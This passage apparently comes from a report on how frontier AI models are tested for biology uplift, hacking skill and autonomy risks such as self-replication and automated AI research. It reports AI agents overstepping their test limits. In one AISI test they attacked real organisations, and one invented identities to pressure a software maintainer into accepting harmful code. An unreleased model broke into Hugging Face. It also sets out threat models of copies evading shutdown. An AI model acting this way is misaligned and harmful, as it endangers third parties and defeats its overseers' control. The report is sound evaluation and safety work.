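Hong and colleagues found signs of a smaller benefit when they looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at all but the last step of assembling DNA. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis, which estimated the model group's success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the result they had registered, because they chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but the pattern across the steps is hard to dismiss.

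### Why good answers did not produce more finished experiments

Part of the explanation is that the models gave wrong answers that an expert might have spotted but the novice participants could not check. To help with assembling the DNA, the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and they often got these wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. This fits AISI's 2025 finding that agents could find the parts of a plasmid and still fail to assemble it.

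Participants also left some of the models' abilities unused. Models had just outperformed experts at interpreting laboratory photographs, yet 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded a picture, even though every participant had received four hours of training in using AI. The questions in the VCT come from specialists who know the right terms and which details to include, while a beginner looking at a cloudy flask knows neither.

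Active Site found that heavier users of the model were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The findings are compatible because Active Site's estimate does not rule out a sizeable effect. AISI's finding could also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and repeat more experiments.

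Participants with and without access to models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to show than to describe. During the trial, those with access came to see the models as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial compared novices using a model with novices using the internet, whereas VCT results compare a model with an expert. A model can outscore a virologist and still add little to what a determined student can find in videos and published methods. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

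Finally, a trial that counts only how many people complete a long procedure can miss real help from a model. If a model raises the chance of success at each of three stages from 40% to 50%, the share of people who complete all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. In groups of 77, that is about five people without the model and ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What newer models and longer trials might change

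The models in this trial date mostly from the first half of 2025, and Active Site published its results in February 2026. Within two months of publication, SecureBio and Anthropic had tested much stronger models. Improvement in DNA design matters most here, because the models' advice on it misled participants. If a model from late 2026 gave the right sequences and materials, an obstacle that stopped many novices could become much smaller. Test scores can't show how many of those novices would then complete the steps that require manual skill.

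Newer agents may also depend less on the user's skill at prompting. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview working alone made an average of 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. A person who needs a written protocol could therefore lose little by letting the model write all of it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Somebody still has to do the bench work and notice what to photograph, although Hong and colleagues point out that better interfaces and automated equipment could reduce that work.

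Some people in the model group might also have finished if they had been given twelve weeks instead of eight, since that group had got further through most of the steps when the time ended. But the last steps may be difficult for reasons a model cannot help with, in which case both groups would have stalled at the same place. The existing data don't show which explanation is right.

A larger trial would narrow the range of plausible effects. Because so few people finish, an ordinary sample-size calculation suggests that each group would need more than 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A trial could use fewer people if it registered progress through the steps as its main measure from the start, because even participants who never finish would then contribute information.

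Even a clear benefit in such a trial would fall well short of showing that novices could make a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let people do each task without relying on their own results from the previous one. Someone working alone would have to manage all of that. However, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because the models and people's familiarity with them are both changing quickly.

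Developers have begun to test whether models help more skilled users. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic already assumes several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic's tests therefore now concentrate on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. The Active Site trial has little bearing on that judgement because its participants were beginners. Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview included biologists with doctorates, but they wrote plans and protocols without carrying them out.

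## Testing hacking skill: from set challenges to networks and real vulnerabilities

Testers can imitate a cyberattack much more closely than the making of a pathogen, because the whole attack takes place on computers. They can build a network, tell an agent to break into it and record what the agent does. As testers moved from single puzzles to practice networks and real software, the results became better evidence about real attacks, but the tests took more work to build and were harder to repeat. In 2026 some tests also resulted in attacks on organisations unconnected to the testing.

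### Puzzles from hacking competitions

InterCode-CTF, an early public set of hacking puzzles for agents, appeared in 2023 and drew on competitions for high-school students. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) chose 40 harder puzzles from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, covering areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. The researchers wrote a script to solve each puzzle, because competition puzzles often break when rebuilt, and failing a broken puzzle would not measure an agent's skill.

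Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested eight models, no agent working unaided solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker puzzles succeeded. The fastest of many teams is likely to be much faster than a typical professional, so these times understate how long most people would need.

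Many of the puzzles were too hard for 2024 models, so scoring only complete solutions would have given the researchers little information. They therefore split each puzzle into smaller questions, such as which file contains a flaw, and gave partial credit. In one example, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly and found the flag, the hidden text that solves the puzzle. The questions also serve as hints, so a flag found this way is weaker evidence of skill than one found unaided.

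The best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% (about 33 of the 40 puzzles) in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments. Most of the rise came in the second half of 2025. By the end of that year, the co-founder of one security company considered public hacking benchmarks "useless", Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

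AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the four levels of experience the institute uses to grade its own hacking tasks. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, should be able to complete the easiest tasks. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten years, and expert tasks more than ten.

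In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. For expert tasks, AISI tested the first model that could complete even one in 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. That gap is under 3 points, while Mythos Preview's score differs by about 4 points between the two reports, so the comparison is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking.

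Puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. A puzzle usually tests one skill, and whoever attempts it knows that it contains a flaw somebody has already found. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines more than 10,000 knowledge questions with puzzles and practice networks, found a pronounced gap between what models know about security and how well they adapt to a situation.

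### Why linked steps are harder

In a cyber range, an agent typically starts with access to one part of a practice network and has to reach a goal in another part. It must find out what the network contains, break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and so on. A failure at any step can end the attack.

A modest gain in an agent's reliability at each step can look like a sudden leap in the share of attacks that succeed. If an attack has ten steps and the agent gets only one try at each, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of completing the attack. At 95% per step, the chance is about 60%.

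Agents can usually retry a failed step, which greatly improves their chance of completing an attack. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of ten steps, a second independent try raises that chance to 99%, and the agent completes the attack about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Real retries are seldom independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the network may make the same mistake twice. A cyber range therefore tests whether an agent notices its errors and tries a different approach, as well as whether it knows how to hack.

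Irregular has tested the same models on isolated tasks and on complete attacks. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 94% success rate on isolated network-attack tasks and 85% on isolated tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. On scenarios that require a whole attack, it averaged 27%, about the rate expected of an agent that must complete twelve steps with a 90% chance of success at each. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 59% on the scenarios and 100% on both kinds of isolated task, so only the scenarios could still measure further progress.

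Models can also rank differently on ranges than on isolated tasks. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AISI's isolated tasks, but on a range it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many isolated tasks. When a model stalls on a range, AISI also cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

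### AISI's practice networks

In one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) earlier ranges, an attacker had to find nine flags in sequence. AISI published results for the first three. It had tested each flag separately, so a model that missed one could still attempt the next. Even with that help, models found the easiest flag increasingly often but seldom found the other two.

AISI's next ranges involve longer attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on both ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that they kept getting further as AISI gave them more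 computing power.

Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps without ever finishing. If AISI had counted only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that completed no steps.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
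|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | not completed | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | not completed | not reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | not reported | failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | not reported | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not reported | not reported | 12 of 12 |

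Failure on a range can be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers of the Cooling Tower range before it reached the industrial equipment, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not say whether the model was good at attacking such equipment. AISI soon tested a newer version that completed the range.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no security staff to fight back, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders matters. The newer GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at complete attacks, but on Irregular's tasks about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

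AISI then built "Zero Energy", a network with stronger security. The designers had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find in The Last Ones, but they left none in Zero Energy, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

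GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on every attempt that ran to completion. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A range that every new model solves can still show how quickly attacks are becoming cheaper, but it can no longer help to rule out dangerous capabilities.

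Zero Energy was still easier to hack than a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, and seven months earlier the best model had succeeded in only 3 attempts in 10 on a network with a planted way in.

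### Known flaws in real software

Testers can avoid designing targets themselves by using flaws that developers have already found and fixed. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce a test that triggers it. Testers can check this test by running it on the versions from before and after the fix. A correct test should trigger the flaw only in the older version.

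The best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20% of the time when CyberGym came out. The agents' attempts also uncovered 34 previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete fixes for old ones.

A written description of the flaw saves the agent much of the search. A newer test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the description and requires the agent to find a flaw, prove that it is real and write the repair. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects. Testing repairs as well as attacks is useful because the same skill can serve attackers or defenders.

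By 2026 models had reached the maximum score on some tests of this type. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they support Anthropic's claim of a large advance in exploitation better than its claim of a similar advance in finding flaws.

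Known flaws also bring back the problem of leaked answers. Developers publish their fixes, and security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how an attack would work, so a model may remember a solution from its training data. Adapting that solution to the software being tested still takes some skill, but the tester cannot easily tell how much of a success was due to memory.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

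A model that finds an unpublished software flaw cannot have read the solution beforehand, so the discovery is strong evidence of ability if the flaw is real and an attacker could use it. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the software's developers have had no days to repair it.

Models can easily report flaws that an attacker could not exploit. The faulty code may never run in practice, or an attacker may have no way of reaching it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark, released in June 2026, that requires the agent to prove its finding by using it to reach a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. The targets are real phones, databases, networks and other systems, and Irregular plants no flaws in them. For each challenge, Irregular hides a piece of text that the agent can obtain only by reaching the goal, though the agent may take any route.

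Irregular can then check how far the finding extends. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system, and Irregular reproduced it in several versions, including the latest. In another case, the model took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protections, so the flaw alone would not have worked against an ordinary user. Irregular reports each new flaw privately to the organisation that can repair it. Until the flaw is repaired, Irregular describes it only in general terms, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

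Testers cannot reuse a discovered flaw to test later models. Once a developer has repaired it, the current version of the software no longer contains it, and a description of it may be in the next model's training data. Counting discoveries is a poor alternative, because the total depends on which software the testers chose, how long they searched and how lucky they were.

FrontierCyber deals with part of this problem by giving every model the same versions of the same systems, with the same goal, tools and starting access. Irregular compares models only if it tests them at the same time, because a challenge can become easier within months as information about a flaw spreads.

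In one such comparison, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had predicted each challenge's difficulty from features such as how complex the system was and how closely security researchers had already examined it.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

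GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. If the predictions were accurate, success rates would fall with each harder level. Irregular expects its predictions to be imprecise and adjusts them using the results. Both models attempted the same challenges, so the overall improvement does not depend on the labels.

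The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the models lacked the skill or that some of those systems have no flaw that anyone could find under the test's rules. Ruling out a dangerous capability requires a test that a dangerous model would pass, and nobody can show that such a model would succeed against a phone with no known flaw. Testers who plant a flaw at least know that a solution exists. Irregular acknowledges that it gave up this advantage to use real systems.

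Testers can also use a model to check their own systems. Over two weeks, engineers at the UK AI Security Institute used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Because people and models worked together, the exercise is better evidence of the models' value to defenders than of what they can do alone.

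### Comparison with people

Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, are the most natural comparison for an agent attacking a realistic target, but most of these tests use less direct comparisons. Cybench uses the times of competition teams. AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, so any claim that a model does "20 hours of expert work" on that range depends on the estimate's accuracy.

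*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared agents with people. In an earlier RAND study, access to AI tools made no statistically significant difference to people's performance on hacking tasks, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The newer study concluded that by April 2026 agents had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

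In hacking, unlike in laboratory work, a model can carry out the steps as well as write them. A novice using a chatbot still has to understand its advice and type the commands, but an agent types them itself, so the user's lack of skill matters less.

### When tests reached real organisations

Human attackers use the internet to find tools and information, so AISI let agents do the same in some of its tests. In July 2026 it ran 122 attempts with seven models on two ranges, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations outside the ranges, in 10 of those attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

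In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

The agents were trying to solve the task. In some attempts, an error in the instructions led them to believe that no solution existed within the permitted limits. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI could not establish whether the agents understood that their targets were real. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack but gave no rules for using the internet.

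The incident also cast doubt on the results. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and other material it had left behind. If attempts can build on earlier ones, they are not independent, and the success rate may be too high.

In another case that summer, Irregular meant to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access. A setup error connected them anyway, and the name of an invented target happened to match a real website. A model broke into that website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, OpenAI had disclosed a separate attack by its models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had reported that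 Claude hacked three companies.

AISI had noticed the activity only on the fourth day, through general security monitoring, and stopped the tests within an hour. It has since begun to introduce real-time monitoring that can block actions outside an evaluation's limits. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and they check that every task has a solution within the rules. Irregular paused the affected tests and added safeguards. OpenAI began reviewing how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows weaker safeguards and what should cause a tester to stop.

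These precautions make the tests safer but may make them less realistic. An agent that cannot reach the open internet has fewer tools than a human attacker, so its failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. AISI is trying to reduce this problem with network controls that restrict an agent's internet access without cutting it off completely.

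## Choosing the autonomy risk to test: self-replication or automated AI research

Tests in biology and hacking mostly assume that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Autonomy tests deal with harm a model could cause by acting over many steps with little human direction. Almost anything an agent does fits that description, so evaluators must choose a particular danger before they write tasks. In 2023 they mostly chose self-replication, in which a model obtains computing power and runs copies of itself without human help. From 2024 some gave priority to automated AI research, in which models develop better models.

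### From a threat to a set of skills

In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's founder explained how evaluators design a test for a given danger. They start with the outcome they want to rule out and write a threat model, a story of how that outcome might come about. They then work out what the AI model would have to do in that story and look for experiments they can run on those activities. Barnes used autonomous replication as her example.

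Replication is worrying because a developer can shut down a model on its own computers but may be unable to shut down copies running elsewhere. The threat also divides fairly naturally into skills. The model needs a copy of its own weights and a way to get computing power, which usually requires money. It must then install itself on the new machines and stay there when somebody tries to remove it. ARC's tests of GPT-4, the twelve tasks in METR's 2023 report and Anthropic's first autonomy threshold all concerned such abilities.

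Testing the skills one at a time is safer than letting a model try to spread, and it shows progress long before any model could complete the whole sequence. But someone then has to judge from the separate scores whether a model could do so.

### What RepliBench measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 evaluations, to test for this threat. Some require a model to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI has published a trend for 11 of the evaluations, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

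That figure is an average success rate on simplified tasks, and the chance that a model could replicate itself is much lower. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access. A hypothetical model that succeeded at the four stages 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time would average 60%, but its chance of completing all four in one try would be under 9% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3). Retries would raise that chance, though the need to stay undetected would lower it. AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

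An attempt can't succeed more often than its weakest stage, so the model in this example could never succeed more than 30% of the time in one try, however good it became at the other three stages. To rule out replication, testers therefore need only one stage that the model reliably fails and cannot avoid, and in 2025 the best candidate was persistence. But testers can't easily be sure that a model has no way to avoid a stage. If a person willingly hosted the copies, the model could skip most of the work, and a model that anyone can download doesn't have to steal its weights.

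These results also predate the models that completed AISI's practice attacks on company networks in 2026. Breaking into machines and keeping access to them are hacking skills, so newer models would probably do better on the later stages than the 2025 models did.

RepliBench measures whether a model can do these things when a tester asks. AISI defines self-replication more narrowly, as a model copying itself without an explicit request. In its trends report, the institute said it had no evidence of models attempting this.

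### How priorities changed

By October 2024 METR had shifted its attention to AI research. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) told an audience that the organisation was testing only the dangerous capabilities of general autonomous agents, "with a focus on AI R&D in particular". METR had taken special care over a small set of tasks that resembled work at leading AI developers.

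OpenAI made a similar change in its safety policy six months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split autonomy, previously a single category, into self-improvement, replication and long-range autonomy. Only self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", alongside hacking and a category covering biology and chemistry. OpenAI promised to measure tracked abilities for each major release and to prepare safeguards before a model crossed a threshold. Replication and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became "Research Categories". OpenAI said it would study these dangers and develop tests for them, but set no capability threshold for replication.

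OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. The sign would be either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or progress equal to a model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. It promised to halt further development of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

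OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be large enough in scale. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that self-improvement met the criteria, but that its threat models for self-replication were not yet mature enough.

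OpenAI also defined replication narrowly. To meet the definition, a model would have to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and cause severe harm through illegal activity, all without using abilities that OpenAI already tracks. A model that paid for its servers by hacking would fall at least partly under the hacking category. The definition avoids counting the same danger twice but leaves out some of the most likely ways for a model to replicate.

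Other groups also wrote about AI research as a danger in its own right. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop, proposed two thresholds for it and four policy recommendations. METR still considered "rogue replication" in its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, along with research automation, which it defined mainly as making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a single programme of work that combines autonomous capabilities with AI research.

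OpenAI's categories may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it published its assessment of Astra's hacking ability in *Path to Astra*.

### The case for testing AI research

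Automated AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that it would produce in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate. OpenAI was concerned that new abilities might then appear faster than its staff could identify the risks, including the risk of losing control of the system.

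Testing would also become harder. At five times the 2024 pace, models would make about 40 weeks' worth of progress in the eight weeks that Active Site's volunteers spent in the laboratory. Forecasts would become less reliable too. METR based its 2025 assessment partly on extending past trends six months ahead, and warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. Automated research could also break it, since six months at five times the usual pace would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress.

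All this assumes that a shortage of skilled work limits research. If researchers already spend much of their time waiting for computing power, faster work will produce a less than proportional gain. OpenAI's second sign of Critical ability avoids this problem by measuring progress directly, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator because the acceleration will have been under way for months by the time the sign appears.

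Research automation can also matter before a model is released to the public, because a developer can use a new model to work on its successor as soon as the new model is good enough. Developers are trying to do this. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of the company's three main goals. Tests run just before release could therefore come too late. Barnes told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the gap between the models developers have internally and the models anyone has meaningfully overseen should not become arbitrarily large.

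This argument favours research over replication less clearly than it might seem to, because METR says that both dangers can arise before release. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring it because it had underestimated what the model could do. The model did not copy itself, but the case shows that a model can reach outside systems before release. The two dangers differ mainly in access, since a developer gives a research agent computers, code and permission to use them, while a replicating model must get its resources from people who may try to stop it.

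For the same reason, research may require less reliability than self-replication. Barnes argued that people can organize the work so that an unreliable agent's failures do little damage. An agent had performed much better when METR split its eight hours of computing time into separate half-hour attempts and kept the best result. An agent that gets a good result in only one attempt in five would get at least one from 16 independent attempts about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A rogue agent may not be able to retry after a mistake. If it faced 16 situations in which a mistake would expose it, and had an independent 80% chance of handling each one correctly, it would get through them all only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶).

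The comparison depends on someone recognising the good result and on failed attempts using few resources. Both conditions hold when an agent is making code run faster, but less so when it is choosing which research idea to pursue. A very large speed-up also requires more reliability than a modest one. If people still have to spend a tenth of the original working time reviewing agents' output, the work can go at most ten times as fast. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code took more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold acceleration would require close to full automation of engineering. Agents could reach OpenAI's High threshold well before that.

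Finally, tests of general agent ability already cover much of what replication requires. A model that can't pursue a goal for a day is unlikely to run a business, evade fraud checks and maintain its own servers. Barnes said in 2024 that she felt "pretty fine" about models that can't do what a person can do in a day, and that she would probably extend this to weeks. METR used one general measure, the length of tasks a model can complete, to judge the risk of both self-replication and automated AI research. It projected that by April 2026 OpenAI's models would have an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 13 hours at most. METR considered even 20 hours too little for either danger, and concluded that both were unlikely over that period.

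METR was also comfortable with this method because agents usually did worse in practice than on its tasks. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A low score would therefore be reassuring, although a high one might overstate the danger.

A general test can replace a replication test only while models do badly on it. Once models can handle tasks of 20 hours or more, testers need to directly examine the skills a model would need to survive on its own. AISI's 20-hour practice attack cannot replace METR's full set of tasks, but models can now complete it, which weakens the argument that general tests are enough.

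### The case for testing replication

OpenAI's change drew objections at the time. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argued that replication belongs among the dangers a company tracks most closely. It rejected defending only against threats that people can describe in detail, especially when models are autonomous, because a capable model might cause harm in a way that nobody had described.

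That objection is hard to turn into a policy, because a company can't prepare for every danger that nobody can describe. But OpenAI's approach has a related problem, because the company says in its framework that it might make replication a tracked category, yet a threat model is unlikely to mature unless somebody keeps testing the skills involved. The UK AI Security Institute's work helps because it sorts autonomy tasks into skills that would come before dangerous abilities, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, so the institute can follow both dangers.

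There is also a strong case that replication would make other dangers worse. Developers protect the public from a model's hacking or biological abilities by monitoring its use, blocking harmful requests and closing users' accounts. These measures work only on computers the developer controls, so a copy running elsewhere could have the same abilities with none of the protections. The OpenAI framework describes a similar problem in its hacking category, where a model able to bypass the company's technical limits could undermine OpenAI's ability to deal with all other risks.

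Replication would also be hard to reverse. A developer can at least try to stop research that is moving too fast by switching off its own machines, but stopping scattered copies would require finding them and getting the computers' owners to cooperate. OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be immediate or impossible to put right, seems to fit replication at least as well as it fits self-improvement.

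The AISI incident of July 2026 suggests that agents can show some of the behaviour relevant to self-replication without being asked to. The incident report describes no attempt to copy a model, but the agents used false identities and reused earlier accounts, both of which would help a model survive outside its developer's control.

Regulation gives developers another reason to keep considering self-replication. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes loss of control among the risks the company must assess. In the highest of its three tiers, a model can, for example, acquire resources and expand its capacity while others actively try to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

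### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement is about whether replication would be dangerous in itself. If copies could cause severe harm only by hacking or helping to make weapons, tests of those abilities would detect the danger, and a separate replication threshold would add little. This holds only if developers respond to a dangerous hacking score with safeguards that also stop the model from escaping. If the safeguards address only misuse by customers, a model could pass every check for misuse and still be able to escape.

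Evaluators also differ over which danger will come first. Some expect agents to speed up AI development before they are reliable enough to survive on their own, because the developer supplies the resources and corrects the mistakes. Those who want to keep testing replication can point to rising RepliBench scores and to open models that need no help from their developer. Replication could also come first if the last parts of research, such as choosing good ideas, prove harder to automate than keeping a server running.

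How soon people could find and remove the copies also matters. If cloud companies usually shut them down within hours, an agent would need far more skill than RepliBench demands to keep its copies running, and general tests might give enough warning. If copies could go unnoticed for months, even a clumsy agent might have time to recover from its errors. RepliBench can't settle this, because its simplified tasks are weak evidence of how well real companies would respond.

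Some dangers, such as an agent sabotaging a developer's work, require neither self-replication nor automated AI research. METR left most such sabotage out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment, partly because assessing it convincingly might require much closer cooperation with the developer. METR has since begun to study whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

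## Building tests of AI research ability

Tests of automated AI research need tasks that resemble research and a reliable way to grade the results, but it is hard to have both. Most tests therefore require an improvement that a computer can easily measure, such as a faster program or a more accurate model. There is no answer key for judgments such as which question a laboratory should study next, so experts have to grade those answers.

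### RE-Bench and normalised scores

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, tests research engineering, the practical work of building AI experiments and making them run better. It has seven open-ended problems that take experts hours, such as writing faster code for the graphics chips that train AI models. Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution to start from, and a program scores the agent's solution. METR gave human experts the same problems to compare their performance with that of agents under the same time limits.

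The problems use different units, such as seconds of running time or the size of a model's prediction errors, so METR converts the results to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution prepared in advance scores 1:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

Suppose the starting code takes 100 seconds to run and the reference solution takes 40. An agent that cuts the time to 70 seconds scores (70 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.5. An agent that cuts it to 30 seconds scores about 1.17. Scores above 1 are possible because the reference solution is good but not necessarily the best possible.

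A normalised score depends on the scale and reference solution that the test's designers choose. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each halving of the running time as equal progress, the 70-second program would score only 0.39. A weaker reference solution would raise every agent's score. An average of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean an agent is halfway to replacing a researcher, and the human experts' scores on the same problems are a more useful comparison.

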